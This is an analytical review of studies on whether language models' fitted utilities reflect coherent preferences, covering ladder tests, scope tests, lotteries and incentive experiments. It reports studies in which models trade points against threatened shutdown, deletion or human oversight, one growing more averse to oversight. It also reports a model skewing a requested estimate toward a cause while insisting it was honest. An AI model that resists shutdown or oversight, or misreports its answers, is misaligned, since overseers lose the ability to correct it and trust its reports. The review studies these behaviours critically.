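| 5 | Strong happiness, above an ordinary good mood | 29 |
| 4 | The original outcome, in which a human is happy | 7 |
| 3 | Mild happiness | 22 |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness | 17 |
| 1 | A faint flicker of contentment | 23 |

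Human reviewers marked 35 ladders for rewriting, and the researchers then used GPT-5.5 to check all 146. They kept the 100 ladders on which GPT-5.5 chose the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons, sorted all seven steps into the intended order, and flagged no serious problem with how the steps changed.

The researchers tested 16 setups, including some models both with and without reasoning. When a model compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average.

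They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, such as "1 alligator is saved from death", running 20 trials of each pair, ten in each order. Each combination of ladder and statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each step, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. If the model's choices respect the ladder, the curve should never dip. On average, only 59.5% of curves never dipped, and individual setups ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%.

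A dip that crosses 50% creates a cycle. For example, the model might choose step 5 over step 4, step 4 over the alligator, and the alligator over step 5. One model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, became less likely to choose human happiness over saving the alligator between steps 3 and 4 of the ladder, and again between steps 6 and 7.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that language models are less coherent than *Utility Engineering* suggested. They think current models show regularities inherited from their training text rather than coherent values.

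### Shuffling the steps

The dips would mean little if the models were ignoring the differences between steps. To check this, the researchers fitted a formula to each ladder:

P(ladder option wins) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c)

Here t is the step number, and β is the effect of moving up one step. The term γ_c measures how easy the fixed statement c is to beat, α sets the starting level at step 4, and σ turns the total into a probability.

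They fitted the formula to 80% of the pairs, used it to predict the rest, and measured its success with AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the formula gave a higher prediction to a randomly chosen answer in which the model picked the ladder option than to a randomly chosen answer in which it didn't. Guessing scores 50%.

The formula can reach an AUC above 50% without using the steps, because some fixed statements are easier to beat than others. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the step numbers among each ladder's 210 pairs and refitted the formula, repeating this 200 times. The average AUC was 66.4% with shuffled step numbers and 91.8% with the real ones. About 95% of the ladder-model combinations scored higher than shuffling could plausibly explain.

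This null model represents a chooser whose answers depend on the fixed statement but not on the step. The language models clearly respond to the steps. But any score that tends to rise along the ladder would also beat the shuffled versions, and a desirability score should do so easily.

### How much a dip means

The 97.3% and 59.5% figures use different standards. The first is the share of individual answers that were right, while the second is the share of curves without a single dip. If we require every direct comparison on a ladder to be right, only 54.5% of the combinations of ladder and model pass, so by that standard the models did slightly worse on direct comparisons than on the curves.

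A curve can dip in six places. If each had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 60% of curves would pass. A curve that rises from 10% to 90% fails if it drops by 5 points even once. On average, the closest curve that never changed direction accounted for 93% of the variation in the models' win rates, so most failed curves were probably not chaotic.

Chance can also produce dips. If two neighbouring steps have true win rates of 50% and 60%, and each is tested in 20 independent trials, the better step would win fewer trials about one time in five. But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes much of the noise, so many of the dips probably reflect something about the texts.

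Still, the study doesn't simulate a chooser with one stable score and realistic noise, as the single-ordering simulations of win rates do. That would be a more relevant baseline for the 59.5% figure than shuffling the steps, which simulates a chooser that ignores them. Without it, we can't tell how far 59.5% falls below what a perfectly stable score would achieve.

The test is also lenient because a flat curve counts as a pass. A program that always chose the fixed statement would pass on all 3,000 curves. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curves were notably flat. Someone might reasonably produce a flat curve because they think saving a life matters more than ten minutes of any kind of happiness, but the curve gives little evidence of whether they can tell the steps apart.

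The lowest score, 10.1%, is for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text. The researchers calculated its win rates from answer probabilities instead of counting repeated answers, so its curves would rarely have ties and even tiny dips would count against it. Without this version, the average pass rate is 62.8%.

### What reasoning changed

The researchers tested six models with and without reasoning before the answer. The table shows how often their curves never dipped and how often they had a statistically significant upward trend.

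| Model | Never dipped, without reasoning | Never dipped, with reasoning | Upward trend, without reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
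| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning reduced dips in five of the six models, by far the most in the GPT-5.4 family, but made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps models use evaluations they have already learned.

Upward trends also became less common in all six models. Reasoning could be making models choose the same side of a comparison at every step, which would produce more flat curves. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models responding less to the steps rather than following them more faithfully.

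GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the larger GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. This is some evidence against the claim that coherence grows with capability, although a difference in the number of flat curves could affect the comparison.

The researchers found that models did worst on contested topics. Without reasoning, pass rates averaged 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion, compared with 68% for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because personal freedom had only three ladders, religion had one, and life and species had four.

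### What passing and failing would show

Suppose a model gives each text one fixed score, and scores step 5 higher than step 4. If the noise is equally large for every option, the model must choose step 5 over any fixed statement at least as often as it chooses step 4 over that statement. A real drop in how often it chooses step 5 counts against a single fixed score, whether the score measures what the model wants or what people would call good. The drop fits better with a model that switches between several orderings, or one that judges a text differently depending on what it is compared with.

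The failures are a problem for both desirability scores and preferences if each is supposed to be a single number, so they are not evidence for a desirability score over a preference.

A pass is hard to interpret because the wording changes along with the outcome. On the happiness ladder, the word-counting program would get 15 of the 21 direct comparisons right (71%). It would always choose the ladder option over the alligator, whose description has only 6 words, so its curve would be flat and pass. But it would fail against "A new species is discovered in the Amazon rainforest", which has 9 words, because step 4 has only 7.

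The program does worse than the language models in direct comparisons, so length alone cannot explain their answers. But the higher steps also contain more emphatic language, and a score that increased with emphasis might do much better. GPT-5.5 also checked whether each ladder changed only the intended property at every step. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed, while 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive.

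Some evidence suggests that longer descriptions can matter. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues had language models choose hotel rooms for a user, then used the choices to calculate how much extra each feature was worth. Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied a value of HK$1,874 for access to the hotel's club. When the researchers removed the description of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, the figure fell to HK$864. The shorter text also left out real benefits, so the fall is not due to length alone. The happiness ladder has the same problem because its wording and content change together.

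A fairer ladder would have a long and a short version of every step, so that the better outcome has the shorter description half the time. Passing would then be evidence against the model choosing by length, but not against it scoring outcomes by desirability, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged which steps were preferable. A model that had learned the same judgements would pass whether or not it cared about the outcomes.

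### Paying more for more

Economists have a similar problem when they try to value things nobody sells, such as a clean river. They often ask people in surveys how they would vote on a policy that raises their taxes, but they have no true price to compare with the answers. One check is a scope test, based on the principle that a larger good should be worth at least as much as a smaller good it contains.

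In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six language models a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. The models advised a household of four on whether to vote for a policy. The researchers varied the improvement, the area it covered, the household's income and the annual tax, which ranged from $20 to $3,000. They estimated a policy's value as the first tax at which fewer than half of a model's votes were "yes".

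At a minimum, support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this test, voting "yes" in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household earned $75,000. GPT-4o mini still voted "yes" 87% of the time at $3,000. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rejected the policy almost every time at that tax level.

The scope tests compared pairs of policies in which one included everything the other achieved. For example, raising all water to at least Level 2 quality includes raising it to at least Level 3, because lower numbers mean cleaner water. A rule that favoured larger numbers would have got this comparison wrong. The only violation was small enough to be noise.

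Another scope test compared the household's local river area with a region about 25 times larger that included it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the larger region a lower value in five of eight comparisons, although only one of these failures was statistically significant. In that case, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same improvement a value of $1,620 for the local area and $919 for the whole region.

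Alexander and Kling acknowledge that a model could pass with a rule of thumb. Suppose a program accepts any tax below 1.5% of the household's income, and halves that limit if the policy covers only distant water. For an income of $75,000, it would pay up to $1,125 for local water and about $560 for distant water. It would also pay up to $1,125 for the whole region, which the tests allow because they only require the larger good to be worth at least as much as the smaller one. This program passes all the tests without using any information about how clean the water would become.

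The scope tests would be harder to pass this way if they required the larger good to be worth strictly more. But the researchers gave the model the role of adviser so that a failure would be an error rather than an unusual taste. Even the stricter tests would therefore mainly show how well a model gives advice, and a financial adviser can correctly estimate what clean water is worth to a family without caring about the river.

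### Whether the amounts agree

Someone can value a larger good more than a smaller one even if the amounts they would pay are inconsistent with each other. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $200 for a hotel room that costs $150, and up to $260 for another that costs $180. The first room is $50 below the traveller's limit and the second is $80 below, so the second could become $30 more expensive before the traveller was indifferent between them.

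Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models' answers fit together in this way. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. In some questions they asked for the most the person would pay for one item, and in others they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make two offers equally attractive.

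The researchers then looked for the set of dollar values that best matched all the answers. They found large disagreements, especially between the two types of question, and repeating the questions would not average these out. They conclude that a single utility function cannot faithfully summarise the answers.

Ford and colleagues measured estimates of someone else's preferences, so their result directly challenges the idea that a learned estimate of what people want is always one stable number. A model could still have a stable score and convert it into dollars differently for each type of question, but then the exchange rate would mean little because it would depend on how researchers asked for it.

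### Lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, to test the sizes of utilities. They fitted a utility for each lottery from the model's choices, as if it were an ordinary option, and compared it with the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.

Expected utility theory requires more than a consistent order. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists continuity and independence among the theory's assumptions, along with completeness and transitivity. Continuity means that if someone prefers a car to a kayak and a kayak to a mug, some gamble between the car and the mug must be exactly as good to them as the kayak. Independence means that a preference between two lotteries depends only on the parts that differ.

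More capable models came closer to the expected utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend for events with unstated probabilities. One such event was a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, whose utility was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances. For these events, the correlation between a model's error and its MMLU score was −0.68.

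This adds evidence, because the distances between fitted utilities need not also predict how a model rates a gamble. The word-counting program would fail this test, because it scores "You receive $100" and "You receive $0" at 3 each, for an average of 3, but scores "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" at 8.

To pass, a scorer must rate a gamble between its possible outcomes and adjust the rating for their probabilities. A desirability score could do this if the model had learned that people find a gamble better than its worst result and worse than its best. For an even gamble, a cruder rule that averaged the good and bad parts of the text might also come close. A 90% chance of $100 would be a better test, because that rule would still put it in the middle.

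A model could more easily pass the election test without calculating probabilities. If it has learned a general attitude toward Democrats, it may apply that attitude to both the party and its candidates, which would place their utilities close together. This shared association with the party could explain much of the result, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign that models combine their evaluations with knowledge of the world.

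### Means to an end

People often value something for what it leads to, such as hard work because it may bring a promotion. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this pattern in 20 two-step scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible results.

Suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time, and taking it easy does so 20% of the time. If a promotion has a utility of 10 and no promotion has a utility of 0, hard work should have a utility of 7 and taking it easy should have a utility of 2. The general formula is

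U(start) = p × U(good result) + (1 − p) × U(bad result)

where p is the probability of the good result. The researchers found the values for the two results that made this formula fit the model's utilities best, then measured the remaining error. The error was smaller for more capable models. When they used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, the error stayed high. They took this as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end.

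A desirability score could produce both findings. People speak well of hard work partly because it tends to bring good results, so a score learned from their writing would already reflect those results. The model would not need to plan ahead or calculate outcomes when it chose.

The test with unrealistic probabilities can't rule this out. If those probabilities appeared only in the researchers' calculations, a high error means only that the model's scores match the real world better than an imaginary one. If the model saw them, the result counts against the original interpretation, because someone who valued hard work only as a way to get promoted should value it less after learning that it makes promotion less likely.

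A more informative experiment would state the new probabilities clearly and measure whether the model's ranking of the starting situations changed. If the model only gave the phrase "working hard" a fixed score, the ranking would stay the same. For the ranking to change, the scores would have to combine the stated probabilities with the value of each result, which is much closer to planning. Even then, the model might be calculating what a sensible person would want.

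### Open-ended answers

In the open-ended questions, such as the one about the museum fire, Mazeika and colleagues counted how often a model's answer was the option with its highest fitted utility. This happened more often in more capable models, and more than 60% of the time in the largest.

This test removes the answer letters, so a bias toward "A" or "B" can't produce the agreement. It also shows that the score behind the forced choices has some influence on other writing. But up to 40% of the largest models' answers were not the highest-utility option, and how far 60% agreement exceeds chance depends on the number of plausible answers. Guessing would match half the time with two paintings to choose from, but only 10% of the time with ten.

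A scorer can pass by using the same score in both formats. Fame would work well for the paintings, because a famous painting is likely to win pairwise comparisons and to come up first in an open-ended answer. Desirability would work too, since people would generally want to save the most admired painting. A stronger test would use questions where the most famous answer, the most popular answer and the model's highest-utility answer all differ.

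### Trading points against threats

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used outcomes that might matter to an AI system itself. They told each model to play a game in which it would choose 1, 2 or 3, receive that many points, and try to get as many as possible. But choosing 3 also carried a penalty, such as a period of shutdown or a chance that someone would delete the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

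The researchers varied the severity of the cost from 0 to 10 and ran each version 50 times. The other costs were less computing power, fewer capabilities and human oversight. A sixth category offered free time for choosing 2. The researchers tested eight models, which made 48 combinations of model and category, and sorted these into four groups.

| Group | What the model's choices did as severity rose | Combinations |
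|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Changed a lot, gradually and in one direction | 1 |
| Threshold | Changed in one direction, often with a sudden switch | 4 |
| Weak | Changed to a statistically significant degree, but less or less regularly | 17 |
| No trade-off | Showed no reliable change, or very little | 26 |

The researchers count only the first two groups, 5 of the 48 combinations, as meaningful preference coherence. The only adaptive case was Gemini 2.5 Pro facing limits on its capabilities. Three of the four threshold cases involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped choosing 3 at the smallest risk, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing it until the risk reached about 50%. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current AI systems lack unified preference structures.

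The figure of 5 out of 48 probably understates how much the models responded. A combination could not count as adaptive or threshold-based if its curve reversed direction even once. With 50 trials, a true rate of 50% will typically be measured about 7 percentage points too high or too low, so a smooth response can easily look irregular. Nine of the 17 "weak" combinations had a swing of at least 80 points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices swung by 100 points as the limits on its capabilities became more severe. The researchers acknowledge that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

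The instructions also make a lack of trade-offs hard to interpret. A model that always chooses 3 is following the prompt's instruction to maximise points. It may have no objection to shutdown, or it may object but follow the instruction anyway.

Passing would not require a preference either. A program that chose 3 whenever the severity was 4 or less, and 2 otherwise, would count as having a threshold-based trade-off, even though it would respond only to a number in the prompt. A desirability score could produce a more flexible pattern by combining the value of an extra point with how bad people would consider each threat.

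Mikaelson and colleagues tested another explanation, that models avoid shutdown or deletion only to keep earning points in later rounds. They added a sentence telling the model that it was playing the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, which counts against that explanation for this model. GPT-4o became more averse to human oversight, although oversight would not have stopped it from earning points.

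GPT-5's response to limits on its capabilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round, which the researchers take as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they collected only 10 answers at each level of severity instead of 50, so the smaller sample may account for the loss of significance.

The researchers also acknowledge that they had no way to carry out the threats or give the models free time. The points had no use outside the game, so a model that recognised this could choose any number without gaining or losing anything.

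## Attaching consequences to the options: good fit without motivation

People often work harder for an outcome they want. Someone who cares about elephants will probably put more effort into a competition essay if winning would pay for elephant protection. If a language model's fitted utilities measure what it wants, offering it a high-utility outcome might improve its work in the same way.

Zhou and Ackerman tested this idea in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026). A utility function fitted the models' choices very well, but the models did not write better when offered the outcomes they had chosen.

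### Writing for a cause

Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, first chose between pairs of outcomes. Each outcome was either a political policy or a number of lives saved, described by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They also rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved within any one religion, country or species.

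Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, the researchers described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. They wrote two versions of each prompt that differed only in the outcome, with one outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. For example, a model might write one essay to save 1,000 Buddhists and another to save one Hindu.

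Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and could declare a tie. If the outcomes made no difference, the high-utility text should win half of the comparisons that had a winner. It won 51.2% of them (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-utility outcome.

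More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie, and the win rate excludes these ties. If we count each tie as half a win, the win rate falls to about 50.6%.

The utilities of the two outcomes differed by 2.18 on average. If both standard deviations were 1, a model would pick the higher-utility outcome about 94% of the time in a forced choice. But this difference had almost no effect on what the models wrote.

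### What the controls rule out

A result near 50% could also occur if the judges did not recognise better writing, if the models could not write any better, or if the models ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman checked these possibilities with further comparisons on the same four tasks.

| First text, compared with second text | Wins for first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
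| High-utility outcome, compared with low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort, compared with no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class", compared with "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In the effort comparison, winning would fund treatment at a children's hospital in both versions, but one prompt also urged the model to try as hard as it could. This urging reliably improved the text in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. It also changed measurable features of the text. For example, it made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a high-utility outcome made them less than 2 words longer.

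The judges tended to favour longer texts, so the 76.8% may partly reflect length. The researchers had also found that a strong appeal to effort did not raise scores on several standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, and had then looked for tasks on which it worked. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much such appeals help in general, but it does show that the experiment could have detected a change in effort.

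The harmful causes were projects that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, such as biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, the texts written for these causes were worse than texts written for no cause, so what the sponsor would fund clearly affected the models' writing.

This control also complicates the result, because in it a consequence did change the quality of a model's work. The model might want the weapons project to fail, or training against dangerous requests might make its writing worse whenever a prompt mentions such weapons. The harmful causes had no fitted utilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether such utilities would have predicted the drop in quality.

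### Could the models still have preferences?

Some readers suggested that the models were already writing as well as they could. The researchers had already checked this. Texts written in response to an appeal to effort easily beat the ordinary children's hospital texts, so the models could improve on those. Texts written for high-utility outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against the same ordinary texts, so the outcomes did not produce that improvement.

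A related explanation is harder to exclude. Developers train chat models to write well whatever the stakes, and this training might keep the quality of a model's writing steady even when the model favours one outcome.

Another reader suspected that the models could tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful causes had changed behaviour in the same kind of prompt, and that the models, in their written reasoning, treated the scenario as real much more often than they expressed suspicion. The second point is stronger, because a model could write badly about a weapons project without believing that anyone would fund it. Letting the models reason before writing the essays did not make high-utility outcomes more effective either.

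The outcomes might also have been too weak to affect the writing. If so, the high-utility text should have won more often as the utility gap grew, but the researchers found no reliable trend. It did win 57.3% of the time in the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps. The researchers traced this to the political policies, where models seemed to write worse for those they ranked very low. That would resemble the effect of the harmful causes, and it suggests that a strongly disfavoured outcome may lower quality even if a favoured one does not raise it.

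Even a real preference may not increase effort. A surgeon may like one patient more than another but operate equally carefully on both. A translator may hope that the fee goes to a particular charity but translate no better because of it. The experiment did not include human writers, so we don't know how much a favoured cause would improve a person's work on these tasks.

The null result is therefore evidence against a motivating preference, but it isn't conclusive. Suppose a preference and a mere score are equally likely at first, and that a null result has a 90% chance if the model has only a score and a 50% chance if it has a preference. With these invented numbers, the null result lowers the probability of a preference from 50% to about 36%.

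The result weakens the inference from good fit much more. A researcher who predicted from the 94.4% accuracy that the models would work harder for their preferred outcomes would have found no reliable support in any of the 28 combinations. Good fit did not show that the outcomes affected how hard the models worked.

Zhou and Ackerman also conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That is true, but a ranking that doesn't lead a model to write better essays could still affect what it recommends or whom it agrees to help.

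### Donation advice and test performance

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports effects of this kind. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed leading models. They used each model's pairwise choices to rank 72 organisations or other entities, then looked for the same ranking in separate conversations.

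The ranking predicted donation advice very well. When a user had won $1,000 and asked which of two entities to give it to, the correlations between the original scores and the advice ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when it involved entities they ranked low.

However, the original question asked which entity had "the most positive impact on the world". A good adviser would recommend that entity to a donor, whatever the adviser wanted. In another test, the user asked how to divide $100,000 and told the model to give more to the more useful entities. The strong correlations show that the models used similar judgements in both settings, but an estimate of social impact is enough to explain the correlations.

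The refusals are harder to explain as good advice, because the user asked for a choice in every case. But low-ranked entities may be more controversial, and developers often train models to be cautious about controversial subjects.

The researchers then tested whether the ranking affected performance. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the user promised to donate $1,000 to a named entity if the answer was correct. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they ranked highly. One showed the opposite pattern, although this result missed the study's significance threshold on the larger set of questions. Two showed no clear relationship.

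The positive effects were small. For one model, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least favoured entities to 89.5% for the most favoured. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks in which models used tools to answer questions or solve computer-security puzzles. They compared only the top five and bottom five entities on these tasks and warned that they could have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on performance. They also suggest that the rankings may be learned associations that don't work like goals. Either explanation would fit the results of the writing competition.

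As a control, the study also had the models put the same entities in alphabetical order, once through pairwise choices and once as a complete list. The two rankings correlated at 0.999 or higher, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for the two rankings by impact. Alphabetical order is an easy test because it has a clear answer, and the control measured whether the two methods agreed, not whether the choices formed cycles. But it shows that models can be more consistent on a question in which they have no apparent stake than they are when ranking by impact.

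### Effort that varies with the recipient

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a ranking can affect effort. In an exploratory experiment, the researchers asked models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient using a payment tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Separately, they asked the models how much they would like a donation to go to each recipient.

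The models generally tried harder for recipients they rated more highly. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With fewer than 20 recipients, the weaker correlations could easily be due to chance. The analysis excluded refusals, but a model might still give up early because it is wary of sending money to a political organisation, and not because it wants the payment to fail.

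In another experiment, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had also made a bet and would donate to a good or bad cause depending on whether the estimate was above a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates toward the side of the threshold that helped the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, just enough to fall below a threshold of 40 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

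An attached consequence can therefore change an answer even when the user asks for accuracy, but this doesn't establish whose values the answer reflects. A Qwen model's reasoning included the point that the user wanted the donation to go to a good cause, so the model may have been trying to please the user. Neither experiment used utilities fitted to forced choices, so the results don't show that a good fit would have predicted the effects.

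### Choosing a task and then doing it

A simpler way to attach a consequence is to make the model perform whichever task it chooses. In August 2026, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues did this with 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. The models chose between different amounts of the same work, between questions to answer, and between professional tasks. For the professional tasks, the researchers stopped each response after 300 tokens but did not tell the models beforehand.

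The first experiment tested whether models avoid tedious work. Each model chose between a short task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetical sorting or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Most models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, and this difference tended to grow with capability. The researchers had matched the two kinds of task for length, so a tendency to write less would not by itself explain the difference.

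The questions differed in many ways at once, so they needed a different control. The researchers labelled 514 questions for 15 features, such as quality, obscenity and how helpful an answer could be. They then estimated the effects of all 15 together, so each estimate held the other features constant. They also corrected for the order of the options, which had a large effect on choices. On the professional tasks, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first option were about 257 to 1 when the two were otherwise equally attractive.

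Questions whose honest answer the user probably wouldn't welcome scored 310 Elo points lower than similar questions without this feature, so they would win about 14% of direct comparisons with them. This was one of the largest effects. Questions that allowed a very helpful answer scored 204 points higher than those that did not.

The controls make it unlikely that length or position alone explains these choices, but the researchers acknowledge that an unlabelled feature could still be responsible. The 20 annotating models also agreed only moderately on the labels.

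Nearly every model's favourite category had another possible confound. The researchers had a language model write its questions, based on essays that models had produced when free to choose any subject, whereas the other questions came from people on Quora. The models might have liked the reflective subjects, or they might have responded to some trace of machine-written text.

Wang and colleagues argue that training does not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers want models to do tedious work. A learned desirability score could still explain some of them. People often complain about repetitive jobs and dread giving bad news, so a model that had learned what people find unpleasant might avoid the same things.

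Having to perform the chosen task also may not make the choice burdensome. The model names its option on the first line and then follows the instruction to complete that task. Researchers could test whether the work affects the choice by offering the same pairs with and without the requirement to do the chosen task. If the choices didn't change, the requirement would have added little to an ordinary forced choice.

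### Reported motivation and behaviour in games

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated more highly. They also performed better on those tasks, with an average correlation of 0.33 between the first ratings and overall performance.

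A reader cited this study to challenge the writing experiment. The researchers replied that its tasks differed, so a motivation rating might be a prediction of how well the model would do. The writing experiment kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

In some tests, Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and added a sentence meant to change the model's motivation. Calling the work meaningless reduced effort and performance. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the models' reported motivation, but encouraging sentences in general had mixed effects on performance. Reported motivation can therefore rise without the work improving, much as a high-utility outcome did not improve the essays.

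Models' choices in questionnaires also only partly match their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences estimated from questionnaires with those estimated from strategic games. The models' questionnaire answers suggested more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than their play did.

### What a link to behaviour adds

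A link to behaviour shows that whatever keeps a model's answers in order also operates in other tasks, as the steering experiments on Gemma's choices and refusals suggest. This counts against the idea that the model uses its score only to answer questionnaires. The link is especially informative when the behaviour isn't just the same question in another form, and asking for donation advice came close to that.

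Consistency across tasks still doesn't show what the score measures. A model might use the same estimate of what people approve of when it chooses an outcome, advises a donor and decides how often to retry a payment.

A more decisive experiment would combine methods from these studies. Researchers could fit utilities to the model's forced choices among recipients, collect people's ratings of the same recipients, and then count how often the model retries a failed payment to each. If the utilities predicted persistence better than the human ratings did, the model's choices would contain information about its behaviour beyond a general sense of what people call good.
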